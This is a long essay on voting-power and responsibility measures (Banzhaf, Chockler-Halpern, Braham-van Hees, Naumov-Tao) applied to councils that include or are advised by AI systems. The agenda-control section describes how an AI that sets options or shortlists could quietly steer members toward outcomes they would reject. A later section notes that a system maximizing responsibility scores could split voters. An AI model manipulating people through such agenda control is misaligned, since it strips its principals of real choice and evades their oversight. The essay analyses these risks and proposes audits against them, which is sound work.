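Real AI systems, even ones built on the same model, might not agree every time. Let q be the probability that the two AIs vote alike. When they do, A is pivotal with probability 1/4. When they differ, their votes cancel out, and A is pivotal if B and C also differ, which has a probability of 1/2. So

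A's chance of being pivotal = q/4 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2 − q/4.

Independent voting means q = 1/2, which gives 0.375 again. If the AIs agree nine times in ten, the answer is 0.275, most of the way to 0.25. An auditor could estimate q from voting records, but the formula assumes that the AIs are no more likely to agree on questions where the people agree. If all five tend to agree because many questions are easy, a high q doesn't show that the AIs share a hidden bias.

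In larger bodies, a fairly small bloc of copies can dominate. Suppose 80 people and 21 copies of one AI system vote by majority. The copies decide the vote unless the margin among the people is more than 20. If each person votes by coin toss, that margin is typically only about 9, so the copies decide about 98 percent of votes. A person's chance of being pivotal is about 0.0055, compared with 0.08 if all 101 voted independently.

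The people on the small council could respond by forming a bloc. Leech describes Coleman's way of calculating whether this is worthwhile, in which a person's power through a group is their power within the group multiplied by the group's power outside it. If A, B and C hold a private vote first and then all vote as the majority did, their bloc has three of the five votes and decides everything, which leaves the AI pair with no influence. Each person has a measure of 1/2 within the group, so each has 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 overall, twice as much as before.

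The agreement could easily break down. If the AIs agree with someone who lost the private vote, that person can join them in the official vote and win 3–2. For the people to keep control, each would have to accept some defeats they could have avoided.

### Choosing what the council votes on

Boudreaux considers agenda control the subtlest of the three routes. An AI system that selects the options can influence the outcome without a vote, and people may never learn what it left out. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says, "The options the AI excludes are just not there anymore." All the calculations so far took two options as given and measured how likely each member was to decide between them, so they leave out the influence of whoever chose those options.

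Consider a council of five people who want to build a library, a clinic or a park on an empty site.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | park | library | clinic |
| C | library | clinic | park |
| D and E | clinic | park | library |

The library beats the clinic 3–2, the clinic beats the park 3–2, and the park beats the library 4–1, so each option loses to one of the others. If the council compares two options first and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order can choose the final result. To get the library, they start with the clinic against the park. The clinic wins, then loses to the library. Other orders produce the clinic or the park. This is an example of Condorcet's paradox, which dates from the eighteenth century.

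In 1976 the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved that an agenda-setter can often do far more than this. Suppose the options vary in at least two respects, and each member judges them by their distance from the one he or she wants most, called the member's ideal point. Unless the ideal points balance exactly, some chain of majority votes leads from any option to any other, including options that everybody dislikes.

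For example, suppose three council members are deciding how much to change spending on schools and roads. A wants no change. B wants $10 million more for schools and no change for roads, and C wants $5 million more for schools and $8.7 million more for roads. The council begins with a sensible compromise, and the agenda-setter then proposes three replacements in turn.

| Schools, roads | Distance from A's ideal | From B's ideal | From C's ideal | Who votes for the change |
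|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5, +3 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.7 | (starting plan) |
| +5, −2.5 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 | A and B |
| −4.5, +3.1 | 5.5 | 14.8 | 11.0 | A and C |
| +14.4, +14 | 20.1 | 14.7 | 10.8 | B and C |

Each replacement is slightly better than the current plan for two members and much worse for the third. After three votes, the council has agreed to spend more on both schools and roads than anyone wanted, and all three members would prefer the original plan. Each member's Banzhaf measure was 1/2 throughout, and every vote passed 2–1, so both members of the majority were pivotal each time.

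McKelvey's result depends on members voting for whichever option they prefer at each step, without considering later votes. Members who foresaw the final outcome could vote against the first change, and in the example they could restore the original plan if anyone was free to propose it again. The agenda-setter also has to know what the members want and control when the voting stops. An AI system that has worked with a council for years might know its members' preferences quite well.

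If the options differ in only one respect, such as total spending, the agenda-setter can't use a chain of votes to move the council away from what the middle member wants. But they may be able to exploit a bad default. Suppose the members want to spend 4, 5 and 6 million, and spending will be zero if no plan passes. An agenda-setter who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer can get 9.9 million. The member who wants 5 slightly prefers this to zero, because it is 4.9 away from their ideal rather than 5, and the member who wants 6 also votes for it.

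Vetoes prevent cycles like the one over the empty site. If every change needs C's consent, the council can cycle only if C prefers the library to the clinic, the clinic to the park, and the park to the library. In the budget example, unanimity would have blocked the first replacement, because C opposed it. But vetoes may also leave the council stuck with the arrangement it started with, which gives whoever chose that arrangement a lot of influence.

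Majority rule allows cycles because it has many decisive coalitions that overlap only slightly. On the empty site, A, B and C are enough to put the library above the clinic, and C, D and E are enough to put the clinic above the park. A consistent ranking would then have to put the library above the park, but only C wants that. So if the council's ranking must always be consistent, and must compare any two options only by how the members rank those two, the overlap between two decisive coalitions must also be decisive. Repeating this argument leaves a single minimal coalition, as in Moon and Boudreaux's end state. If the consistency requirement also covers ties, Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that this coalition contains just one person. A council with many minimal coalitions spreads power widely, but it also gives an agenda-setter cycles to exploit.

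An AI system can also control the agenda by making a shortlist. Suppose three people must choose one of four contractors, and each ranks the four independently and at random. An AI system narrows the list to two, and the three people choose between those by majority vote. If the AI has the rankings and uses them to help a particular contractor win, it can pair that contractor with one that a majority ranks lower. This fails only if the contractor would lose to each of the other three, which has probability 2/9, so the AI succeeds with probability 7/9. If the shortlist were random instead, a member's favorite would be on it half the time and would then win three times in four, so the member would get their first choice with probability 3/8. Each member's Banzhaf measure in the final vote is 1/2 in both cases.

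People are already designing systems in which AI supplies the proposals. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), one mediator suggests compromises to groups throughout the process, and group members vote on them against the status quo. In the simplest version of the model, members vote for a proposal if it is closer than the status quo to what they most want, as McKelvey assumed. The mediator is meant to help people find something they can agree on, and one that did this honestly could be very useful. But a mediator with other aims could lead the same voters to a different outcome.

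To measure agenda control, an auditor has to treat the choice of options as part of the decision and count whoever makes that choice as a player. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* similarly argues that meaningful collective control of AI requires attention to every point where someone makes a decision about it, though the paper is about how people control AI, not how AI affects councils. Often the full set of possible options is unknown, and then nobody can calculate the influence of the person or system that narrowed it.

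Boudreaux suggests some simpler warning signs for the "agency audits" that RAND is developing. An auditor could track how often people override an AI system's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. The override rate is hard to interpret because it could fall if the recommendations have improved or if people have stopped checking them. It is also of little use for assessing a shortlist, since a council that always picks one of the two options it receives has not overridden anything.

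Boudreaux writes down some ideas before asking an AI model for help, out of concern about accepting whatever the model offers, and this habit might work better as a test. Council members could do the same before they see a shortlist. An auditor could then check how often the AI left out their ideas, and ask the members to vote between each omitted idea and the winning option. If the omitted ideas often beat the winner, the shortlist is probably keeping the council from options it would prefer. But majority preferences can form cycles, so some omitted ideas would beat the winner even if the AI had chosen the shortlist fairly. The auditor would therefore need to compare these results with those from a random shortlist.

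## The 11–0 election: degrees of causal responsibility

Suppose 11 people vote between two candidates by majority rule, and all 11 vote for the same one. No voter is pivotal, as in the 3–0 vote that Abizadeh and Vetta discuss, yet it would be odd to say that none of them helped the candidate win.

The most familiar test of causation treats an act as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened *but for* that act. By this test, the only votes that cause an election result are those of pivotal voters, which is an odd conclusion. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018), first published in 2004, replaces the yes-or-no test with a number that depends on how close each voter came to being pivotal.

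### Causes in a structural model

The degree of responsibility builds on a definition of causation by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Their definition uses a *structural model*, a list of variables with equations for how each variable depends on the others. The model of the election has 11 variables for the votes and one for the winner, with an equation that picks whoever has at least six votes. To find out what would have happened if somebody had voted differently, an analyst changes that person's vote and recalculates everything that depends on it.

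Halpern and Pearl apply the but-for test both to what actually happened and to *contingencies*, in which some other variables have different values. If five of the 11 voters had chosen the loser, the result would have been 6–5, and each of the six remaining votes would have been pivotal. Any of the 11 votes could be among those six, so each counts as a cause.

Without some restriction, contingencies would make too many things causes. Chockler and Halpern give the example of two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If Suzy had not thrown, the result would have depended on Billy, which seems to make his throw a cause. The definition avoids this by requiring that the outcome still occur under the contingency even if the analyst resets the steps between the act and the outcome to their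 actual values. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If Suzy doesn't throw and Billy's rock still misses, the bottle stays whole, so his throw is not a cause. This works only if the model records which rocks hit, because both throws count as causes in a model that records only who threw.

### Counting the changes

The *degree of responsibility* of an act for an outcome is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. The degree is 0 if the act was not a cause. In the 11–0 election, five other votes would have to change before any one voter was pivotal, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, no other vote has to change, so each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. The five losing voters have a degree of 0. In a 1001–0 election, each voter's degree is 1/501.

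Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, notes that Halpern has since changed the definition of causation. The new version holds other variables at their actual values instead of changing them. Under this definition, no single vote is a cause of an 11–0 result, but any six votes together are. Each voter still has a responsibility of 1/6, as one of a group of six.

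Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might be a better name, because the number doesn't reflect how many other people were just as critical. Someone who casts the only vote in a 1–0 election has a degree of 1, and so does each of the hundred voters who win 100–99. Halpern was working with the economist Itzhak Gilboa on a definition that would use the Shapley value to distinguish these cases. If the hundred winning voters are the players and the 99 opposing votes stay fixed, each winner's Shapley value is 1/100.

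The degree also ignores the size of each person's contribution. In another example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and a second dumps 100. The porch can hold only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give both people a degree of 1/2, but by their own definition it should be 1, since removing either load would have saved the porch. They suggest giving more weight to larger contributions, but this doesn't help here because the weights matter only when some other variable has to change first.

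American courts often don't reduce responsibility in this way. If two rocks break a $100 bottle at the same instant and either alone would have broken it, each thrower has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But under the doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner can recover the full $100 from one thrower if the other has no money.

### Choosing the variables

A voter can have different degrees of responsibility in different models of the same election. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers an election in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both support the winner. If neither can split their votes, the smaller voter could never have mattered and has a degree of 0. If they can, the larger voter might have split 4–4, which would have made the smaller voter pivotal, so the smaller voter's degree is 1/2. Halpern also mentions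 a variant that uses the fraction of possible changes that would make someone pivotal. Here, three of the larger voter's eight possible changes would make the smaller voter pivotal, so the degree is 3/8.

The choice of variables matters a lot when an AI system advises the voters. Suppose two of the three friends choosing a restaurant by majority always follow the same AI assistant's suggestion. It suggests Thai, and all three vote for Thai. If the model contains only the three votes, each friend has a degree of 1/2, because one other vote would have to change before theirs could change the result. If the model also includes the suggestion, each friend still has 1/2, but the suggestion has a degree of 1, because a different suggestion would have changed two votes and therefore the result. An auditor who left the assistant out would find three equally responsible friends and miss that the suggestion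 had a higher degree than any of their votes.

Even in the larger model, the third friend's 1/2 looks too high, because it depends on a contingency in which one of the others ignores the assistant, which never happens. Halpern describes an extended definition that ranks situations by how normal they are and excludes contingencies less normal than what actually happened. If ignoring the assistant counts as abnormal, the third friend's degree falls to 0. But Halpern admits that this gives the person building the model a lot of freedom, because a suitable ranking can stop almost any cause from counting as one.

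### Blame and the firing squad

The degree of responsibility assumes that the analyst knows exactly what happened and how the world works. Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame* to allow for what the person knew before acting. It is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that the person considered possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was:

degree of blame = Σ (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation).

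In a hypothetical firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, one rifle has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks that all ten rifles are equally likely to be the live one, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Responsibility and blame can differ completely. A marksman who wrongly felt certain of holding the live rifle would have a blame of 1 and a responsibility of 0. A doctor who gave a patient a drug without knowing of its fatal side effect could have a responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0. If the doctor should have known, Halpern's definition allows the analyst to calculate blame from the beliefs the doctor ought to have had. Whether someone acted wrongly also depends on their intentions and on what else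 they could have done, which Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out.

### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Legal scholars have a test for causation that applies to results like 11–0. An event is a cause if it is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning that it belongs to a set of actual events that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. Halpern credits H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré with first describing the test and Richard Wright with working it out in detail. Any six of the 11 votes were enough to elect the winner and any five were not, so each of the 11 votes is a cause by this test.

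This test gives only a yes or no, but the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees used it in 2009 as the basis for degrees of causation. A simple way to get a number from it is to count the smallest sufficient sets that include a given voter. Any six of the 11 votes form such a set, so there are 462 sets, and each voter belongs to 252 of them, or 6/11.

Halpern objects that the test never defines "sufficient". Suppose Claire poisons Pamela's tea, Pamela drinks it, and David shoots her dead before the poison works. The poisoning and the drinking seem sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright replies that the set must also include the fact that Pamela was alive when the poison took effect. Halpern doesn't see how this helps, since a person who drinks the poison will be dead either way. The objection is serious for murders but matters much less for elections,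 because the voting rule specifies exactly which sets of votes are enough.

### Removing supporters one at a time

The two-thirds credit that Abizadeh and Vetta give each voter in a 3–0 majority vote comes from their recursive measure, which scores a voter in any combination of votes as follows:

- A pivotal voter scores 1.
- A voter who voted against the outcome scores 0.
- Anyone else gets the average of their scores in all the votes where one supporter of the outcome switches sides and the outcome stays the same.

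If the voter is still not pivotal in one of those votes, the calculation repeats from there. In the 11–0 election, it switches supporters to the other side one at a time until the result is 6–5, where each remaining supporter is pivotal. Each of the 11 voters is equally likely to be among the final six, so each scores 6/11, which is also the share of smallest sufficient sets that include that voter.

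The two calculations can differ when voters have unequal weights. Abizadeh and Vetta give an example in which voters A, B, C and D have 5, 4, 3 and 2 votes, and a motion needs 8. If all four vote yes, B is not pivotal, so the calculation involves switching each voter to no in turn.

| Who switches | Yes votes left | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1, because C and D have only 5 without B |
| B | 10 | 0, because B now opposes the outcome |
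| C | 11 | 1, because A and D have only 7 without B |
| D | 12 | 1/2, from repeating the calculation |

In the last row, A and C could pass the motion without B, so the calculation needs another step. If B also switches, the motion still passes and B scores 0. If C switches instead, A and B are left with 9 votes, so B is pivotal and scores 1. If A switches, the motion fails, so this case doesn't count. B's score for the row is the average of 0 and 1, which is 1/2. B's overall score is therefore (1 + 0 + 1 + 1/2)/4 = 5/8.

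The same steps give A 3/4, C 5/8 and D 1/4. Chockler and Halpern's degree is 1/2 for all four voters, because each needs just one other voter to switch before becoming pivotal. The recursive measure does much better, since D's two votes make no difference in most situations.

The measures also disagree about large majorities. In a 1001–0 election, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/501, because hundreds of other votes would have to change before any one vote became decisive. Abizadeh and Vetta's recursive score is 501/1001, or almost exactly one half, because a majority of the votes would still have been needed if supporters had dropped out at random.

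Abizadeh and Vetta calculate a voter's power before the vote by averaging the voter's scores over all combinations of votes, treating them as equally likely. B's power in the weighted example is 53/96, or about 0.55. With three voters, each has a power of 2/3 under majority rule, where the Banzhaf measure is 1/2, and 5/12 under unanimity, where the Banzhaf measure is 1/4.

Besides the postulates about veto-holders, Abizadeh and Vetta prove that the measure satisfies six more groups of conditions. A voter's power depends on the rule and not on the voter's name. A voter has zero power exactly when they can never be pivotal, and adding such a voter doesn't change the others' power. A voter who can replace another in every winning group has at least as much power as the other, and more if the other can't always replace them. A voter does not lose power by receiving all or part of someone else's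 vote. A bloc has at least as much power as its strongest member. Finally, two voters do not gain power by quarrelling, which means that they can no longer achieve anything by voting together that one of them couldn't achieve without the other.

These conditions are mostly reasonable, and several come from earlier work by Felsenthal and Machover. Abizadeh and Vetta wrote their own definition of a quarrel because they found earlier ones unsatisfactory. Their proofs cover only monotone rules, so the odd-or-even rule has no recursive score.

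### How people assign responsibility

Experiments suggest that people judging responsibility consider how close someone came to being pivotal, but also other things. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum described committees of three or five politicians to 208 participants in the United States. Each description gave the members' parties, the number of votes the policy needed, the party that supported it and how everyone voted. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible a particular member was for the result. Each participant saw 17 of the 170 situations.

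Ratings rose with Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. But people also held members more responsible if they voted differently from most of the committee or against their own party, and they held members more responsible for passing a policy than for stopping one. A statistical model that included all these factors explained 62 percent of the variation in average ratings. In it, raising a member's degree from 1/5 to 1 adds about 12 points to the rating, and voting alone on a committee of five, instead of with all four others, adds about 22 points.

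Earlier experiments on teams had found the opposite of what the degree of responsibility predicts. Suppose two teammates both fail at a task. If the team needed only one success, either teammate could have changed the outcome alone, so each has a degree of 1. If the team needed both to succeed, each has a degree of only 1/2, but participants held them more responsible in this case.

Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, tested an explanation based on how important each person's success looked beforehand. They called this *criticality*:

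criticality = 1 − (chance that the team succeeds if this person fails) / (chance that it succeeds if this person succeeds).

Each person's criticality is 1 if both must succeed, and 1/2 if one success is enough and the other person succeeds half the time. When Lagnado and colleagues varied the task and the players' results, both criticality and closeness to being pivotal affected people's judgments. In the voting study, criticality mattered only when the statistical model also included how unexpected a vote was.

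Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, asked 40 people how important and how surprising particular votes were in 27 five-person committee decisions. When a policy needed only one vote and got exactly one, participants rated that vote about 22 points more important than a vote for a policy that needed all five and got them, even though both votes were pivotal. This fits Chockler and Halpern's suspicion that winning 1–0 feels different from winning 100–99, although the voters' parties also differed between the two cases. The ratings of importance and surprise accurately predicted how responsible a second group of participants considered the voters. In further experiments, importance mattered more for judgments of responsibility, and surprise for judgments of wrongdoing.

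These results are good evidence about how people assign credit and blame but a poor guide to influence, because a politician who breaks with the party has no more votes than a loyal one.

### Teams of artificial agents

In a vote, everyone acts once, but artificial agents that work as a team act many times, and what one does often depends on what the others have already done. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) extended the definitions to such agents, each of which may see only part of the situation.

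Triantafyllou and colleagues found that existing definitions can blame an agent that had no control. In one of their examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the water or the wine, and an assassin who sees this poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, and the victim dies from the wine. On Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had gone into the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. The assassin has the same advantage as someone who votes last under the odd-or-even rule after seeing all the other ballots. Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition accounts for what each agent knew when acting, and it does not count the bodyguard's choice as a cause.

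They also found that an agent could lower its own degree of responsibility by behaving worse. Suppose an agent poisons someone's water and would have done so at only one moment. Its degree of responsibility for the death is 1. If its policy were instead to poison the water at every opportunity, more of its actions would have to change to save the victim, and its degree would fall to 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues fix this by not counting an agent's own further misdeeds in its favor. They also let the analyst consider how many different causes an agent took part in, not only the one that gives it the highest degree.

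The effect of these changes was tested in a simulated card game in which two teams of two bid for prizes, using games that one team failed to win. The largest combined change in the two agents' degrees of responsibility after correcting for the flaws in existing definitions ranged from 50 to 112 percent, depending on the method. In one five-round game that ended 0–0, the calculation found 19 combinations of causes and contingencies. Most of the responsibility fell on one agent when the method used little of this information and on its teammate when the method used more. An auditor could therefore change which agent looks mainly responsible by choosing a different method.

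Selmonaj and colleagues' 2025 method credits an agent for making others more certain what to do. It doesn't start from a particular outcome, so it can't assign responsibility for a specific failure.

### Rewarding narrow margins

The degree of responsibility would be a bad target for an AI system meant to preserve people's influence. The table shows its values when 11 people decide by majority.

| Result | Degree of responsibility, each winner | Total | Recursive score, each winner | Total |
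|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1.8 | 6/11 | 6 |
| 9–2 | 1/4 | 2.3 | 2/3 | 6 |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 6/7 | 6 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

A system that maximized the total degree of responsibility would have an incentive to divide the electorate. It could raise the total from 1.8 to 6 by persuading five people to switch to the losing side, and the same candidate would still win. Maximizing the total of the recursive scores would create no such incentive, because that total is 6 at every margin. But a system that maximized only the winners' scores would still have an incentive to make results close.

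Engineers often want the degree of responsibility to be low. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check whether a system can tolerate faults. If three components do the same job and one is enough, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system keeps working when any two fail. A component with a degree of 1 is a single point of failure. Similarly, if every member of a committee has a degree of 1, a single mistake or bribe can change the result.

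The next table gives both measures for the four test rules when all three voters vote yes.

| Rule | Voter | Degree of responsibility | Recursive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | each | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Unanimity | each | 1 | 1 |
| Dictatorship | A | 1 | 1 |
| Dictatorship | B or C | 0 | 0 |
| Odd-or-even | each | 1 | not defined |

Under the odd-or-even rule, everyone is pivotal however the vote goes, so everyone's degree of responsibility is 1. The degree of responsibility therefore has the same limitation here as the Banzhaf measure.

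The degree of blame can show the problem, because it depends on what a voter could have expected beforehand. Suppose each of the other two voters is equally likely to vote yes or no. Chockler and Halpern's definition then gives the following degrees of blame (or credit) for the proposal's passing.

| Rule | Voter | If the voter votes yes | If the voter votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | each | 5/8 | 0 |
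| Unanimity | each | 1/4 | 0 |
| Dictatorship | A | 1 | 0 |
| Dictatorship | B or C | 0 | 0 |
| Odd-or-even | each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Under majority rule, for example, a yes voter's degree of responsibility is 1 if the other two split, which happens half the time, and 1/2 if both vote yes, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. Under the odd-or-even rule, a voter is just as much to blame for the proposal's passing after voting no as after voting yes. An auditor who looked only at the column for yes votes would miss this, and the odd-or-even rule would look better than unanimity.

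## Committees in which no one answers for the result

A hospital committee of three must decide whether to adopt a new drug. Hospital rules allow this only if the drug is both safe and effective, so the members vote on those two questions and let the results determine the decision.

| Member | Is it safe? | Is it effective? | Should we adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
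| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority view | yes | yes | no |

Each question gets a yes by 2–1, so the hospital adopts the drug, although B and C both think it shouldn't. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit made this problem, the *discursive dilemma*, well known. If the rules also require the drug to be affordable, the hospital could adopt a drug that every member of the committee opposes. One member might doubt only its safety, another only its effectiveness and the third only its affordability, and all three questions would still pass 2–1.

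Suppose the drug then harms patients. Pettit argued that no member is responsible in such a case, since all of them opposed the decision. Yet each member had influence over it. Every question passed by one vote, so any member could have blocked the drug by changing one yes to a no.

### When a void can occur

In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009), Braham and van Hees considered conclusions like Pettit's too quick. Their *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) sets three conditions for a person to be responsible for a result. The person must be able to plan and to tell right from wrong. The person's action must have been a cause, meaning a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. The person must also have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to be a cause.

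To make the last condition exact, they define an action's *avoidance potential* as the probability, given the person's own beliefs about what the others will do, that the action will not be a cause of the result. The condition holds if another available action had a higher avoidance potential than the one the person took.

A *responsibility void* is a result, or some feature of it, for which nobody meets all three conditions. Braham and van Hees think the hospital committee has no void, because its members could reasonably have stopped the drug by voting against their own beliefs on one question. Someone who thinks members must always vote sincerely would still find a void, which Braham and van Hees call a *normative* void.

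False beliefs can produce an *epistemic* void. Suppose three councillors each have good reason to be certain that the other two will vote against a motion. All three vote for it as a protest, and it passes. Each believed the motion would fail whichever way they voted, so voting no would not have looked any safer.

In 2011 Braham and van Hees argued that responsibility voids are too unusual in committees to worry about. They later found this argument unconvincing for other kinds of collective outcome. In their example, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each must choose between Grand Central Station and Café Central, and each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either. They go to different places and miss each other. Neither is responsible, because neither could have chosen a place that gave them a better chance of meeting.

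The friends are in the same position as voters under the odd-or-even rule. When three people vote under that rule and each expects the others to toss coins, a yes and a no have the same avoidance potential, 1/2. So on this test nobody is responsible for the result, although everyone is always pivotal and has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. Under majority rule, the avoidance potential for the motion's passing is 1/4 for a yes vote and 1 for a no vote, so everyone who votes for a successful motion is responsible for its passing. Unlike the Banzhaf measure, this test depends on whether voters could tell which way to vote.

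### Voids or fragments

Closing every void leaves responsibility *fragmented*, meaning that different people are responsible for different features of the same result. Braham and van Hees describe an economics department choosing between Ben and Alice, who both work on social choice theory, and Charlie, an econometrician. The committee's votes are tied three ways, and the chair breaks the tie for Ben. The member who voted for Alice shares responsibility for hiring a social choice theorist but not for hiring a man, and the reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie.

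Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure with at least three possible outcomes has neither voids nor fragmentation, one person can force any outcome. They take the smallest group that can secure some outcome and show that if it had more than one member, a single member could have secured the outcome alone. Decisive coalitions shrink in a similar way in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

They reject dictatorship and think that institutions should not allow voids, so they accept fragmentation. They admit that fragmentation has drawbacks, since it invites arguments about who is more to blame and can separate what people are responsible for from what they value. In the 2000 US presidential election, people in Florida who voted for Ralph Nader were responsible on this account for George W. Bush's victory there, because they could have voted for Al Gore, even though most of them were politically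 much closer to Gore than to Bush. If they had switched to Gore, they would have been responsible for Nader's defeat instead.

### Gaps and diffusion

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) uses a stricter test. A person is *counterfactually responsible* for a result if, at some point during the procedure, they could have followed a plan that guaranteed a different result whatever the others did. A procedure has a *responsibility gap* if it can produce a result for which nobody is counterfactually responsible.

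A companion paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025), studies the opposite problem. A procedure allows *diffusion* if two or more people can be responsible for the same result. Suppose Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. The president could have signed the bill, and Congress, which the model treats as one agent, could have overridden the veto, so both are responsible for the bill's failure and each can blame the other.

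The next table shows how many of the eight combinations of three people's votes leave nobody, one person, or several people responsible by this test under each of the four rules. When people vote in turn, A goes first and C last, and each hears the earlier votes.

| Rule | Way of voting | Nobody | One person | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | all at once | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | in turn | 4 | 2 | 2 |
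| Unanimity | all at once | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Unanimity | in turn | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Dictatorship of A | either | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Odd-or-even | all at once | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Odd-or-even | in turn | 0 | 8 | 0 |

When A, B and C vote in turn and the majority decides, there is a responsibility gap whenever A and B agree, since neither could have guaranteed the opposite result. If A votes yes and the other two vote no, responsibility is diffuse, because either B or C could have passed the motion by voting yes.

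Only dictatorship and the odd-or-even rule with members voting in turn always leave exactly one person responsible. Under the odd-or-even rule, that person is C, who votes last and so controls the outcome. A designer who wanted one person to answer for every decision would have to choose between a dictator who votes first and one who votes last.

Naumov and Tao prove that something similar holds for a much larger class of procedures. They call a procedure an *elected dictatorship* if, however it unfolds, there comes a point at which one person can secure any of the possible outcomes alone. The "election" can be any earlier steps that determine who this person is. When everyone can see all earlier moves, they prove the following:

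- A procedure with a yes-or-no outcome has no gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.
- If people act one at a time, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship.
- If only two people take part, acting one at a time, any procedure without diffusion is an outright dictatorship, in which one of them can secure any outcome from the start.

The results about diffusion do not hold in reverse. In the model of the presidential veto, Congress is a dictator because it can kill a bill at once or pass it over a veto, but responsibility can still be diffuse. The results also do not cover secret ballots. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but by their test it does so only because nobody is responsible for anything.

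### Why removing diffusion creates a dictator

In the proof for people who act in turn, Naumov and Tao first simplify the procedure by merging successive moves by the same person and removing moves that make no difference, after showing that this doesn't change who is responsible for what. If one person, say Xavier, then makes the last choice between different outcomes, he is responsible for whichever one he picks, because he could have picked another.

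Suppose Yvonne could have ended the matter with a no, but she passed it on to Xavier, who chose yes. Either of them could have prevented the yes, so responsibility is diffuse. The same would be true if Yvonne could have sent the matter down a path on which yes was impossible. To avoid diffuse responsibility, every path must therefore keep every outcome open until the last choice, and whoever makes that choice is a dictator at that point.

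With two people, the procedure is then a race to become the dictator. If two people play a game that one of them must win and both see every move, one of them has a winning strategy. That person can become the dictator and choose any outcome, so they were in control from the beginning. This argument fails for three people. If A chooses whether B or C will decide, none of them can guarantee an outcome at the start, but B or C will end up in sole control.

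Removing diffusion of responsibility therefore means taking away people's power to stop things. The launch rule for American Minuteman missiles is designed to give people that power. After the president gives the order, two officers must turn keys 12 feet apart at the same moment. If the missile launches, the president and both officers are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. A designer could end this diffusion by letting one person launch the missile alone.

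The two-person theorem applies to a person who oversees an AI system. If the system proposes an action and the person approves it, either could have prevented the action. As long as they act in turn, they can avoid diffusion only if one of them has complete control, and a score that counted only diffusion would not show which one.

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, are more optimistic. They point out that many nontrivial procedures have neither problem when people answer only for bad results. In one example, judges will disqualify Ann, Bob and Charles's dance team unless a man and a woman on it wear matching costumes. If the three choose their costumes simultaneously, nobody can guarantee a match. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, so both are responsible for a failure. If she chooses last, only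 she is responsible. Having her choose last is a good solution for a dance team, but it works by giving her control of the result.

Choosing who decides first doesn't always make someone responsible. In many US states, a clemency board and the governor must both support a petition to spare a prisoner's life. If neither supports it, neither is responsible by this test, whoever goes first, because neither could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live. Braham and van Hees's test holds both responsible, which seems right. Many of the gaps in responsibility come from requiring a guarantee, which is as strict here as it was for measuring influence.

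Large procedures are also hard to check. Jiang and Naumov prove that when a logical formula describes the rule, deciding whether the rule is free of diffusion is complete for the complexity class Π₂, and deciding whether it is free of gaps is complete for the next class, Π₃. Most complexity theorists expect neither problem to have an efficient general solution. An auditor could still check a small committee by listing every case.

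### Responsibility by degrees

These tests give only a yes or no for each person. Heitzig and Hiller (2020), in *Degrees of individual and groupwise backward and forward responsibility in extensive-form games*, instead propose degrees of responsibility for individuals and groups. Their main motivation was climate change, where many parties act over a long time without knowing all the consequences. They distinguish *backward-looking* responsibility, for a choice already made, from *forward-looking* responsibility, which concerns how much may depend on a choice still to come.

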